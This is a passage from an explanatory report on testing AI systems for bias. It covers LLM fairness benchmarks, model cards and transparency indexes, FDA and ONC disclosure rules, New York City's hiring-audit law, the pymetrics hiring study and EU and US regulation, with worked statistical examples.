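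Identical treatment is a safer default in some settings. Wang, Phan and colleagues agree that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination. In their tests, prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, because the models also made distinctions where they should not have.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the low scores. They argue that models can often recognise relevant differences, but default to equal treatment when they have to judge whether a difference matters and answer the question in a single step. They therefore had models first decide whether the situation called for equal or different treatment, and then use that decision to answer. They tested ten models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and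 Kimi K2.6, on the four value-based benchmarks. The two-step method gave higher difference awareness than four other ways of prompting in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

This is good evidence that how an evaluator asks a question affects the score, and that a low score does not prove a model lacks the ability. It is weaker evidence of better judgement, since the 28 wins count only difference awareness, and a model can raise that score by distinguishing between groups more often. Zhang and colleagues also found that giving a model the correct answer to the first step sometimes failed to improve its final answer or made it worse.

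The dispute affects how evaluators should interpret counterfactual tests. A model that assesses a CV differently because of the applicant's name has almost certainly made a mistake. But CAFFE's questions about gay men and straight men may deserve different answers, because the two groups' experiences differ. Before running a test, an evaluator should write down which pairs of prompts should get the same answer and which should get different ones, and score the two sets separately.

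## Testing what the documentation discloses

A hospital or employer that can't run these tests itself has to rely on what the developer has published about the model. Evaluators can test that documentation too, by listing the facts it should contain, scoring how many it includes, and checking those facts against the model or its data.

### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The creators use it to explain why they built the dataset, who is in it, how they collected and labelled the records, and which uses to avoid. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed the model card, a short document that covers one trained model's intended use, its training and test data, and its results for each subgroup, including intersections such as darker-skinned women.

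System cards describe a whole product, which may combine a model with filters and other safeguards. They became common for language models after OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023. They can be very long, but developers decide what to include.

Researchers have adapted these formats for medicine. *Healthsheet* (2022) is a datasheet for health data, and *SMART* turns the model card into a seven-section template for clinical models. One example card in *SMART* describes a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic lung disease over 12 months. The card limits the model's use to hospital outpatients aged 40 or over with a confirmed diagnosis, so a doctor can tell whether a particular patient qualifies.

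For an evaluator interested in bias, seven items matter most:

| Item | Specific enough to use | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The decision, the users, and the people the model is not for | Compare it with how the buyer will use the product |
| Data sources and demographics | Places, dates, and the number of people in each subgroup | Recount from the data |
| Label definition | The exact recorded event and time period | Relabel a sample from the original records |
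| Results by subgroup | The measure, the number of people with the outcome, and a confidence interval | Recalculate from the developer's test results, then test on local data |
| Threshold | The exact value behind the published results | Look up the setting in the installed product |
| Known failures | The group or condition, and how much worse the model does | Test the model on such cases |
| Version and date | The version tested, and when | Compare it with the installed version |

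### Scoring a card in three steps

An evaluator can score each item with three questions:

1. Is the item present?
2. Is it specific enough to use?
3. Does it hold when checked against the model or the data?

An item moves to the next step only if it passes the previous one. If the developer refuses the access that the third step requires, the evaluator should record the item as unchecked rather than passed. Missing items are worth counting even where a law requires publication, because compliance can be poor, as with New York City's hiring audits.

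The second step depends on judgement, so two raters should score every card independently and report how often they agreed before discussing their differences. Suppose they apply this step to seven items in each of ten cards. Both say yes to 42 items, both say no to 14, and they disagree on the other 14, with each rater saying yes to seven of those. They agree on 56 of 70 items, or 80%.

Some of that agreement is luck. Each rater said yes to 70% of the items, so they would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time even if they answered at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

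κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A result of 0.52 suggests that the raters need a clearer definition of "specific enough". Kappa can be low when nearly every item passes, even if the raters rarely disagree, so they should also publish the percentage of items they agreed on.

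Now suppose a hospital is considering a model that warns of sepsis. Here are four items from its card:

| Item | What the card contains | Present? | Specific? | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults on general wards, to prompt a nurse to examine the patient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demographics | "A diverse patient population" | Yes | No | – |
| Results by subgroup | True positive rate at a threshold of 0.5: 85% for Black patients (170 of 200) and 86% for White patients (344 of 400) | Yes | Yes | No |
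| Known failures | Nothing | No | – | – |

The evaluator obtains the developer's test scores and recalculates the subgroup results. At the product's threshold of 0.5, the model caught 132 of the 200 Black patients with sepsis (66%) and 320 of the 400 White patients (80%), a gap of 14 points. The published results show a gap of one point, but they match a threshold of 0.3, which the product does not use. Chance can't explain the discrepancy, because both calculations use the same patients. The developer may have made an honest mistake, but the model would still miss about a third of the hospital's Black patients with sepsis if its patients resemble those in the test.

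Three of the four items pass the first step, two pass the second and one passes the third. An evaluator should report all three totals, because a single score of "75% complete" would describe only the first step.

Without the developer's scores, the hospital could run the model on its own patients. This would better show how the model will work there, but it would be a weaker check on the card, since the hospital's results could also differ from the card's because its mix of patients is different.

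### Documenting a model and explaining a decision

People also use "transparency" to mean explaining individual decisions, which is different from documenting a model. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), participants rated possible signs of transparency. "Document training data" and "explain determining factors" were separate items, and 68% of participants called each essential. More participants, 84%, called human review of decisions essential.

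*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* reviewed 16 studies of what health professionals think of such explanations. Most of the tools ranked the model's inputs by importance or used SHAP, a method that assigns each input a share of the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction. If the average predicted risk is 10% and a patient's is 35%, SHAP might attribute 15 of the 25 percentage points to a blood test, 7 to age and 3 to heart rate.

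An explanation of a single prediction could help a doctor spot a mistyped blood test result, but it doesn't show how often the model misses sepsis in Black patients. For the algorithm that used health costs as a proxy for health needs, an accurate explanation of one patient's score could have listed past bills and diagnoses without showing that the target was wrong. A model card can include the target and the error rates, but not why the model flagged a particular patient. An evaluator should score explanations and model cards separately.

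### How much AI companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), its third edition, uses 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use. Each indicator has notes on what satisfies it and an example of an adequate disclosure, so the index covers roughly the first two scoring steps.

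| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team searched public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the team compiled the other six | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points from the year before, and Mistral's by 37.

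The average fell partly because the test changed. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, and fewer companies wrote them than in 2024. Some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

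Training data was among the areas where companies were least open, so outsiders can rarely check whom it represents. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on, so outsiders can't tell whether a model that scored well on BBQ was trained on the questions.

The index is of limited use for judging bias because none of its 100 indicators is devoted to results by demographic group. A company could score 95 without publishing any such results.

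Some information is also moving out of public view. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that developers increasingly share information privately, and that voluntary commitments and recent laws encourage this. Private disclosure may help a regulator, but it does not help a hospital choose between products. The report tracked 13 developers and drew on more than 150 documents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

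### What medical device makers publish

The FDA authorised a record 168 AI devices in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the public summaries for all of them. Only 15.5% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the device correctly clears).

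An earlier study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found less disclosure, with no demographic information about the people in the tests for 95.5% of devices and no assessment of bias for 91.3%. The few assessments mostly concerned sex and age. The two studies may have counted differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. As with pulse oximeters, manufacturers may also have run tests that the summaries leave out.

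Evaluators also need results for each demographic group, as well as information on who took part. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* reviewed 545 studies of radiology products, of which 453 included both sexes. Researchers recorded patients' sex in 366 of these 453 studies but published results by sex in only 59. In the other 307, they had the data to compare results by sex but either did not make the comparison or did not publish it. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to break results down by subgroup. The odds rose by about 4% a year, with a confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise.

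Japan has a similar gap. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covered 20 approved products, none of which came with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three came with results by scanner brand, so their developers evidently knew how to break results down. For one lung nodule detector, sensitivity was 65% on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines.

### Reporting guidelines for prediction models

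Many clinical models first appear in a journal article, and the main checklist for these articles is TRIPOD+AI. It is a 2024 update of TRIPOD, a guideline for studies that predict a diagnosis or the course of a disease, and it includes an item on fairness.

Reviewers who score articles against these checklists get very different averages. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* covered 53 studies. Those using machine learning met 28% of TRIPOD+AI on average, and those using conventional statistics met 38% of the older TRIPOD. Because the checklists differ, this is weak evidence that machine learning researchers report less. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* found average adherence of 60% across 28 studies of cancer patients. The two reviews cover different topics, and one group of reviewers may have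 scored more strictly.

An average can hide poor reporting on the items that matter for bias. All 28 cancer studies described their participants, but only five adequately covered an item that includes variation in performance. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* reviewed nine studies of breast cancer reports. All nine fully described who was eligible, but only one fully reported its approach to fairness, and six left it out.

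Studies also often omit calibration. Of the 75 sepsis studies reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, 64 gave an AUC but only 38 reported calibration. The reviewers still rated the reporting as good in 41 of the studies. An evaluator should therefore check individual reporting items before relying on a total score.

### The US rule for health-record software

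Hospitals often run predictive tools inside their electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies this software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all acute care hospitals outside the federal system use certified products.

Since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool have had to show users 31 facts about the tool, which ONC calls source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, training data, known risks and performance. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI* also lists the process the developer used to ensure fairness. For some attributes, though, a developer could comply by indicating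 that the information was not available, so a card could satisfy the rule and still fail the first scoring step.

ONC repealed the requirement in October 2026 through *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule known as HTI-5. The rule also ends the duty to manage the risks of these tools, including monitoring them for declining performance, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old requirements still apply in early December.

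A separate rule against discrimination still requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, but hospitals may now find it harder to get that information from developers. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

### Does disclosure improve models, or only paperwork?

ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the cards, and that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute. It also found no published research showing that the requirement had helped health organisations choose or use AI better. ONC said removing the requirement would reduce costs and encourage innovation.

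California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the repeal, partly because of what it learned from an inquiry into hospitals that it began in 2022. Many hospitals reported relying on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased, and said vendors kept important information secret. Some had removed race from their data but had not checked whether this reduced bias. California also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important.

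Neither side has shown much about the models themselves. The survey measures what people want, which may differ from what they use. ONC's lack of evidence is unsurprising, since it proposed the repeal in December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect. Clinicians may also be the wrong people to count. According to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters on the proposal argued that the real readers are the teams who buy the tools and monitor their safety. A study of how often those teams rejected or changed a tool after reading its card would be more informative, and the repeal makes a before-and-after comparison possible.

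The best evidence that openness can improve a model comes from the health-cost algorithm, whose manufacturer tested a better label after outside researchers documented the problem. Those researchers had far more access than a typical model card provides, so the case supports giving evaluators access more than it supports publishing model cards.

The transparency index shows that outside pressure can at least produce more disclosure. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators while taking part. The lower scores in 2025 suggest that these gains may not last without a continuing incentive. The radiology review found no clear increase in subgroup reporting over time, which lends some support to doubts that voluntary reporting will improve by itself.

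Cards can also mislead. California's letter cites a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI developer that, according to the letter, "was making false claims about its products to providers". Checking only that a card exists would not catch such claims. California concludes that regulators should improve the cards rather than abolish them. That seems right if someone checks the cards' contents; otherwise, the critics' complaint about paperwork is hard to answer.

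### Why developers withhold data

Developers most often withhold details to protect commercial secrets, since rivals could copy a valuable dataset or method. Developers of certified health software also told ONC it was unacceptable that competitors selling similar tools outside the certification programme did not have to disclose as much. Makers of language models probably also withhold details because of copyright, since a detailed list of sources could help rights holders sue. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Disclosing health data could also compromise patients' privacy.

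These are reasonable grounds for withholding raw data, but they apply less to most of what a bias evaluator needs. A developer can publish a label definition, a threshold, and error rates with counts for each subgroup without releasing any records. If a group is so small that the counts might identify someone, the developer can withhold that group's figures and explain why. An auditor can check the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

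Once the repeal takes effect, US hospitals will have to negotiate for this information themselves. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and requiring the vendor to supply them again with every model update. A hospital that wants to check subgroup results should also ask for the test scores behind them, because the attributes alone would not have revealed the wrong threshold in the sepsis example.

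## Bias audits required by law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, employers may use certain hiring and promotion tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year, and many employers must publish the results. The law was one of the first of its kind in the US, and researchers have since examined both the audits and the city's enforcement.

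### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses statistics or AI to replace human judgement or substantially assist it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition.

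For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so that Black women, for example, get their own ratio.

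An impact ratio based on scoring rates can differ greatly from one based on the employer's decisions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, a ratio of 0.33.

The city's official guidance, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets out other requirements:

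| Subject | What the city requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The audit date, the source of the data, the date the employer began using the tool, and each group's size, rate and impact ratio | The format, and where older audits go |
| Groups | Sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations | Age, disability and other characteristics; auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data |
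| Data | Records from real use of the tool, or "test data" if there are too few | How to create the test data, and what counts as too few |
| Pooling | An employer may rely on data from several employers if it contributed its own or is using the tool for the first time | Whether the jobs are of the same type |
| Unknown groups | The number of people whose sex or race is unknown; auditors may not guess it | How those people could change the result |

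The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, because the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a separate agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles complaints of violations.

This approach is defensible because a low ratio doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, and an automatic ban might remove a tool that treats people more equally than the recruiters it replaced. Publication at least gives applicants, journalists and lawyers information they can act on. But it helps only if people can find the audits and the audits describe the tool as employers use it.

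### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of a particular tool and position. The reports covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Companies missing from the reports may have broken the law or may have decided that their software fell outside it, and an outsider can't tell which.

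Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone.

One audit may contain more than 20 ratios, and small groups can produce low ones by chance, so the 53% does not mean that half the tools were biased. If a tool selects half of all applicants regardless of race, a group of 50 still has about a 6% chance of a selection rate below 40%. Compared with a large group selected at 50%, that group would have a ratio below 0.8. An audit with 12 such groups would have at least one low ratio about half the time. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8.

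The audits had more basic problems too:

| Problem | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Some applicants' race or sex was missing | 83% of audits |
| No date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires one | 86% of audits |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate | 54% of audits |
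| Test data instead of records from real use | 16% of reports |
| Type of data unclear | 9% of reports |

Some of the test data was clearly invented. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Random scores will usually show little difference between large groups, whatever the tool does, so an audit based on them does not measure bias in the tool.

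Even when an audit uses real data, the data might come from other employers. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits of HireVue's hiring tools posted by different companies, including JetBlue, Pfizer and Burlington. The audits may have pooled data from several employers, which the city allows, but applicants to one of these companies could not tell how much of the audit concerned that company's own hiring.

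Comparing audits over time was also difficult. The researchers could find 2024 counterparts for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers or auditors posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the previous results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard format that software can read, and a requirement to keep old audits online.

### How missing data could change the result

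If applicants decline to state their race, an auditor can still calculate how much this might matter. Suppose 100 applicants say they belong to Group B, and the tool selects 40 of them. Another 50 applicants give no group. In the worst case for Group B, all 50 belong to it and the tool rejected them all. In the best case, all 50 belong to it and the tool selected them all:

lowest rate = 40 / (100 + 50) = 27%

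highest rate = (40 + 50) / (100 + 50) = 60%

If the group selected most often has a rate of 50%, the published impact ratio is 40 / 50 = 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths threshold. The true ratio could be as low as 0.53, or Group B could have the highest rate.

Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. For 70% of the impact ratios, the lower bound was below 0.8. The applicants who withheld their race are unlikely to all belong to the same group, so the researchers also calculated the bounds assuming that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. If Group B makes up 20% of known applicants, it is assigned 10 of the 50 unknown ones, and its rate lies between 40 / 110 = 36% and 50 / 110 = 45%. Under this assumption, 28% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8.

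Both calculations keep the other groups' rates fixed, so the real uncertainty could be greater. The 70% figure shows how little the audits can rule out, while the 28% figure is probably a better guide to how often missing data matters in practice. Neither figure estimates how many tools are biased.

Auditors could narrow the range at almost no cost, because they know which of the unidentified applicants the tool selected. If it selected 20 of the 50, the worst case is that Group B includes only the 30 it rejected, and the best case is that it includes only the 20 it selected:

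lowest rate = 40 / (100 + 30) = 31%

highest rate = (40 + 20) / (100 + 20) = 50%

Local Law 144 does not require employers to publish the selection rate for people of unknown race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require this. This seems better than letting auditors guess applicants' race from their names and addresses, since errors in those guesses can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is.

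### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Their firm sells bias audits, so it may benefit from stricter enforcement.

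The 17 potential violations are unconfirmed. But the review could also have missed many more, because the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit. An employer that ignored the law completely would not have been on those lists.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find such employers. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even with a working helpline, applicants may not know that software rejected them or whether its audit was adequate. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are complying.

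The city replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But Timko and Schmidt report that the city declined to investigate all the potential violations or to set up a process for finding others without a complaint. An employer that never publishes an audit may still have little reason to expect a fine, even though fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

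### What pooling hides

Better enforcement would not solve a problem with the calculation itself. Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs, each with 1,000 applicants from each group:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 400 (40%) | 600 (60%) | 0.67 for Group A |
| Finance job | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) | 0.67 for Group B |
| Both jobs together | 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 (50%) | 1.0 |

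The pooled audit shows perfect equality, although the tool fails the four-fifths test for both jobs. The tool's preference for Group B in warehouse hiring does not help Group B applicants who want to work in finance.

Pooling can also create a gap that no employer caused. Suppose the warehouse selects 60% of applicants from both groups and the finance firm selects 30% from both. If 800 people in Group A apply to the warehouse and 200 to the finance firm, and the numbers are reversed for Group B, the pooled selection rates are 54% for Group A and 36% for Group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67.

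### The study of 4 million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of pooling in real decisions. The vendor pymetrics provided records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants to these positions play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. The researchers treated the other applicants, about 42%, as rejected, because positions received 2,404 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to read them all.

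Across all positions combined, pymetrics' models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio fell below 0.8, which agrees with an earlier analysis by pymetrics' researchers. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, which they argue is how US guidelines on employment discrimination are meant to be applied. They counted adverse impact only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

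| Group | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | Extra applications the models would have recommended at the top group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.87% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.74% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.56% | 647 |
| White | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.82% | 1,519 |

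The 25.87% is a share of applications, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports it as a share of applicants. A higher share of Black applicants, 30.70%, applied to at least one such position. The 25.87% also doesn't mean that the models wrongly rejected a quarter of Black applications, since the 11,513 extra recommendations amount to about 7% of them.

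The figures were higher still for people grouped by both race and sex. Of Black women's applications, 43.84% went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The corresponding figure for Black men was 35.43%. Part of the increase may come from the method, because each group's selection rate is compared with the highest group's rate, and dividing applicants into more groups tends to raise that highest rate.

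### How the study handled small positions

Following federal guidance, Bommasani and colleagues left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. For the rest, they divided the difference in selection rates by the amount of variation expected from chance:

z = (rate A − rate B) / √[p(1 − p) × (1/n(A) + 1/n(B))]

Here p is the selection rate for both groups together, and n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of applicants in each. A gap is significant at the usual 5% level if z is at least 1.96. If a model selects 9 of 15 White applicants and 6 of 15 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.67 but z is only 1.1, so the position does not count. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, z is 3.5, so the position counts.

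They also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which reduced the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82. The main result is therefore unlikely to come from noise in small samples, but the study probably missed real disparities in positions with fewer applicants.

Missing data is a bigger problem, as it is for Local Law 144 audits. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four groups in the table. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low as a result, because more complete data would add people to the count and bring more positions above the 30-person minimum. That is plausible for the number of people affected, but including the missing data could make the gap for any single position larger or smaller.

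The results do not show that any employer broke the law. US law may allow a test with adverse impact if the test is relevant to the job and no equally effective alternative would discriminate less, and the study had no data on how well applicants would have performed in the job. Many of the positions may also have been outside the United States. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, though more than half gave no country, and London was the most common city.

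The study also does not explain why the gaps arose. In *Q&A*, an interview with the researchers (Smith, 2026), Sarah Bana offers two plausible but untested explanations. She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. Willingness to take risks, for example, may differ between people who grew up in poverty and people who did not. She also suspects that the current employees on whom pymetrics trained its models were not very diverse.

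### Rejection by every employer

The researchers used the same data to examine a harm that impact ratios do not measure. If many employers use one vendor, they may all reject an applicant who scores badly on its models. An applicant's game results stay on file for 330 days, and 42 of the models served more than one employer.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If four employers each rejected 42% of applicants independently, only about 3% of people would be rejected by all of them (0.42⁴). Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to, and still found that more people were rejected from every position than independent decisions would produce. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, were rejected from all ten.

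The researchers also analysed an earlier experiment for comparison, in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Universal rejection in that experiment was about as common as chance would predict. The comparison is suggestive but inexact, because the experiment measured calls from employers instead of a vendor's recommendations, and the researchers had to decide which of the invented CVs counted as the same person.

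The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and got results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them. But when the researchers simulated applications to a more realistic range of jobs, a person needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

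Some overlap is expected, since a well-qualified applicant should do well with several employers even if each decides separately. The study has no measure of applicants' ability, so it cannot show how much of the excess is unfair. It does show that testing each employer's tool alone would miss the people whom a shared vendor keeps out of many jobs.

### The vendor's position

*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. However, Harver had published a Local Law 144 audit ten months before the study came out. The firm BABL AI completed the audit in July 2025 using data from 2024, and pymetrics summarises it in *Understanding Your Assessment*.

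This audit pooled the results of all the models. Black applicants had the highest selection rate, at 59.0%, and the lowest published ratio for race was 0.914, for Asian applicants. BABL AI gave the tool a "PASS" in every category. The results might reflect real improvements since 2022, or pooling might again hide differences between positions. The results are consistent with both explanations, so they do not refute the study.

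The "PASS" is also weaker than it sounds, because under BABL AI's criteria a company whose ratio falls below 0.8 must justify it but does not automatically fail. The auditor states that it did not certify the tool as "bias-free", while pymetrics tells its clients that the audit shows the tools are "fair and unbiased". At least 126,000 people in the data had given their sex but not their race, nearly half of those whose sex was known.

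The vendor still deserves some credit, because it gave independent researchers its data and had no power to veto the results. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They propose that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU already does for large online platforms.

The study's main recommendation is to measure adverse impact for each position. This would work well for large employers, but a firm with 40 applicants for a job could not learn much from its own figures. Grouping similar jobs, a possible compromise, hid the disparities in nearly every occupational group in the study. An auditor could instead publish the pooled ratio along with the number of positions tested, the number with significant adverse impact, and the number with too few applicants to test.

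### What EU law requires

Local Law 144 requires audits only of a tool's outcomes, whereas Article 10 of the EU's AI Act regulates the data used to build it. Developers of high-risk systems must use training, validation and test data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

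Hiring tools count as high-risk. The duties for them begin in December 2027, because amendments the EU adopted in 2026 postponed the August 2026 date that Bommasani and colleagues give. Until then, European employers can buy a hiring tool whose developer has not had to meet Article 10.

Article 10 sets no fairness metric, impact ratio or minimum sample size. This suits a law that covers both exam grading and credit scoring, where different errors matter, but it leaves developers to decide what is sufficient. A draft European standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, is meant to give them more detail. If the European Commission formally recognises the final version, developers who follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

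New York requires an independent auditor, who has to make only a few calculations. The EU requires much broader work, but developers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own compliance, and an outsider may never check it unless a regulator investigates.

Testing by ethnicity, religion or disability also needs sensitive data, which EU privacy law generally forbids organisations to process without a specific legal basis. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data if they could not detect or correct bias in another way, for example with synthetic data. They had to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. The 2026 amendments cover this use of sensitive data in a new Article 4a.

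Permission to use such data removes one obstacle, but applicants can still decline to provide it. European evaluators will probably need missing-data bounds as much as New York's auditors do. Sex and age are not specially protected categories, so bias by sex or age is easier to test.

### What US law requires

No federal law specifically requires a bias audit for hiring software. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination, including disparate impact, whether a person or a program makes the decision. But in April 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). The order cannot repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue, but they now have less reason to expect help from the government.

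Illinois and California regulate employers' use of AI without requiring bias tests. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to notify people when they use it, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026). This makes employers responsible for the result. Under California regulations in force since October 2025, courts may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias, or failed to, when someone brings a discrimination claim.

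Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering important decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it required many users to assess their systems every year. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026 to allow time for changes, so summaries of the 2024 version may be out of date.

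New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how algorithmic tools and automated employment decisions affect employees. The findings could fill a gap in the published audits, which report who passes the software's screening but not who is hired.

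## What happens when the tests are left out

Outside a few settings such as New York hiring, organisations can mostly decide for themselves whether to test a model for bias. The best figures on what they decide come from US hospitals, because the American Hospital Association added questions about bias testing to its yearly technology survey in 2023.

### How many hospitals test

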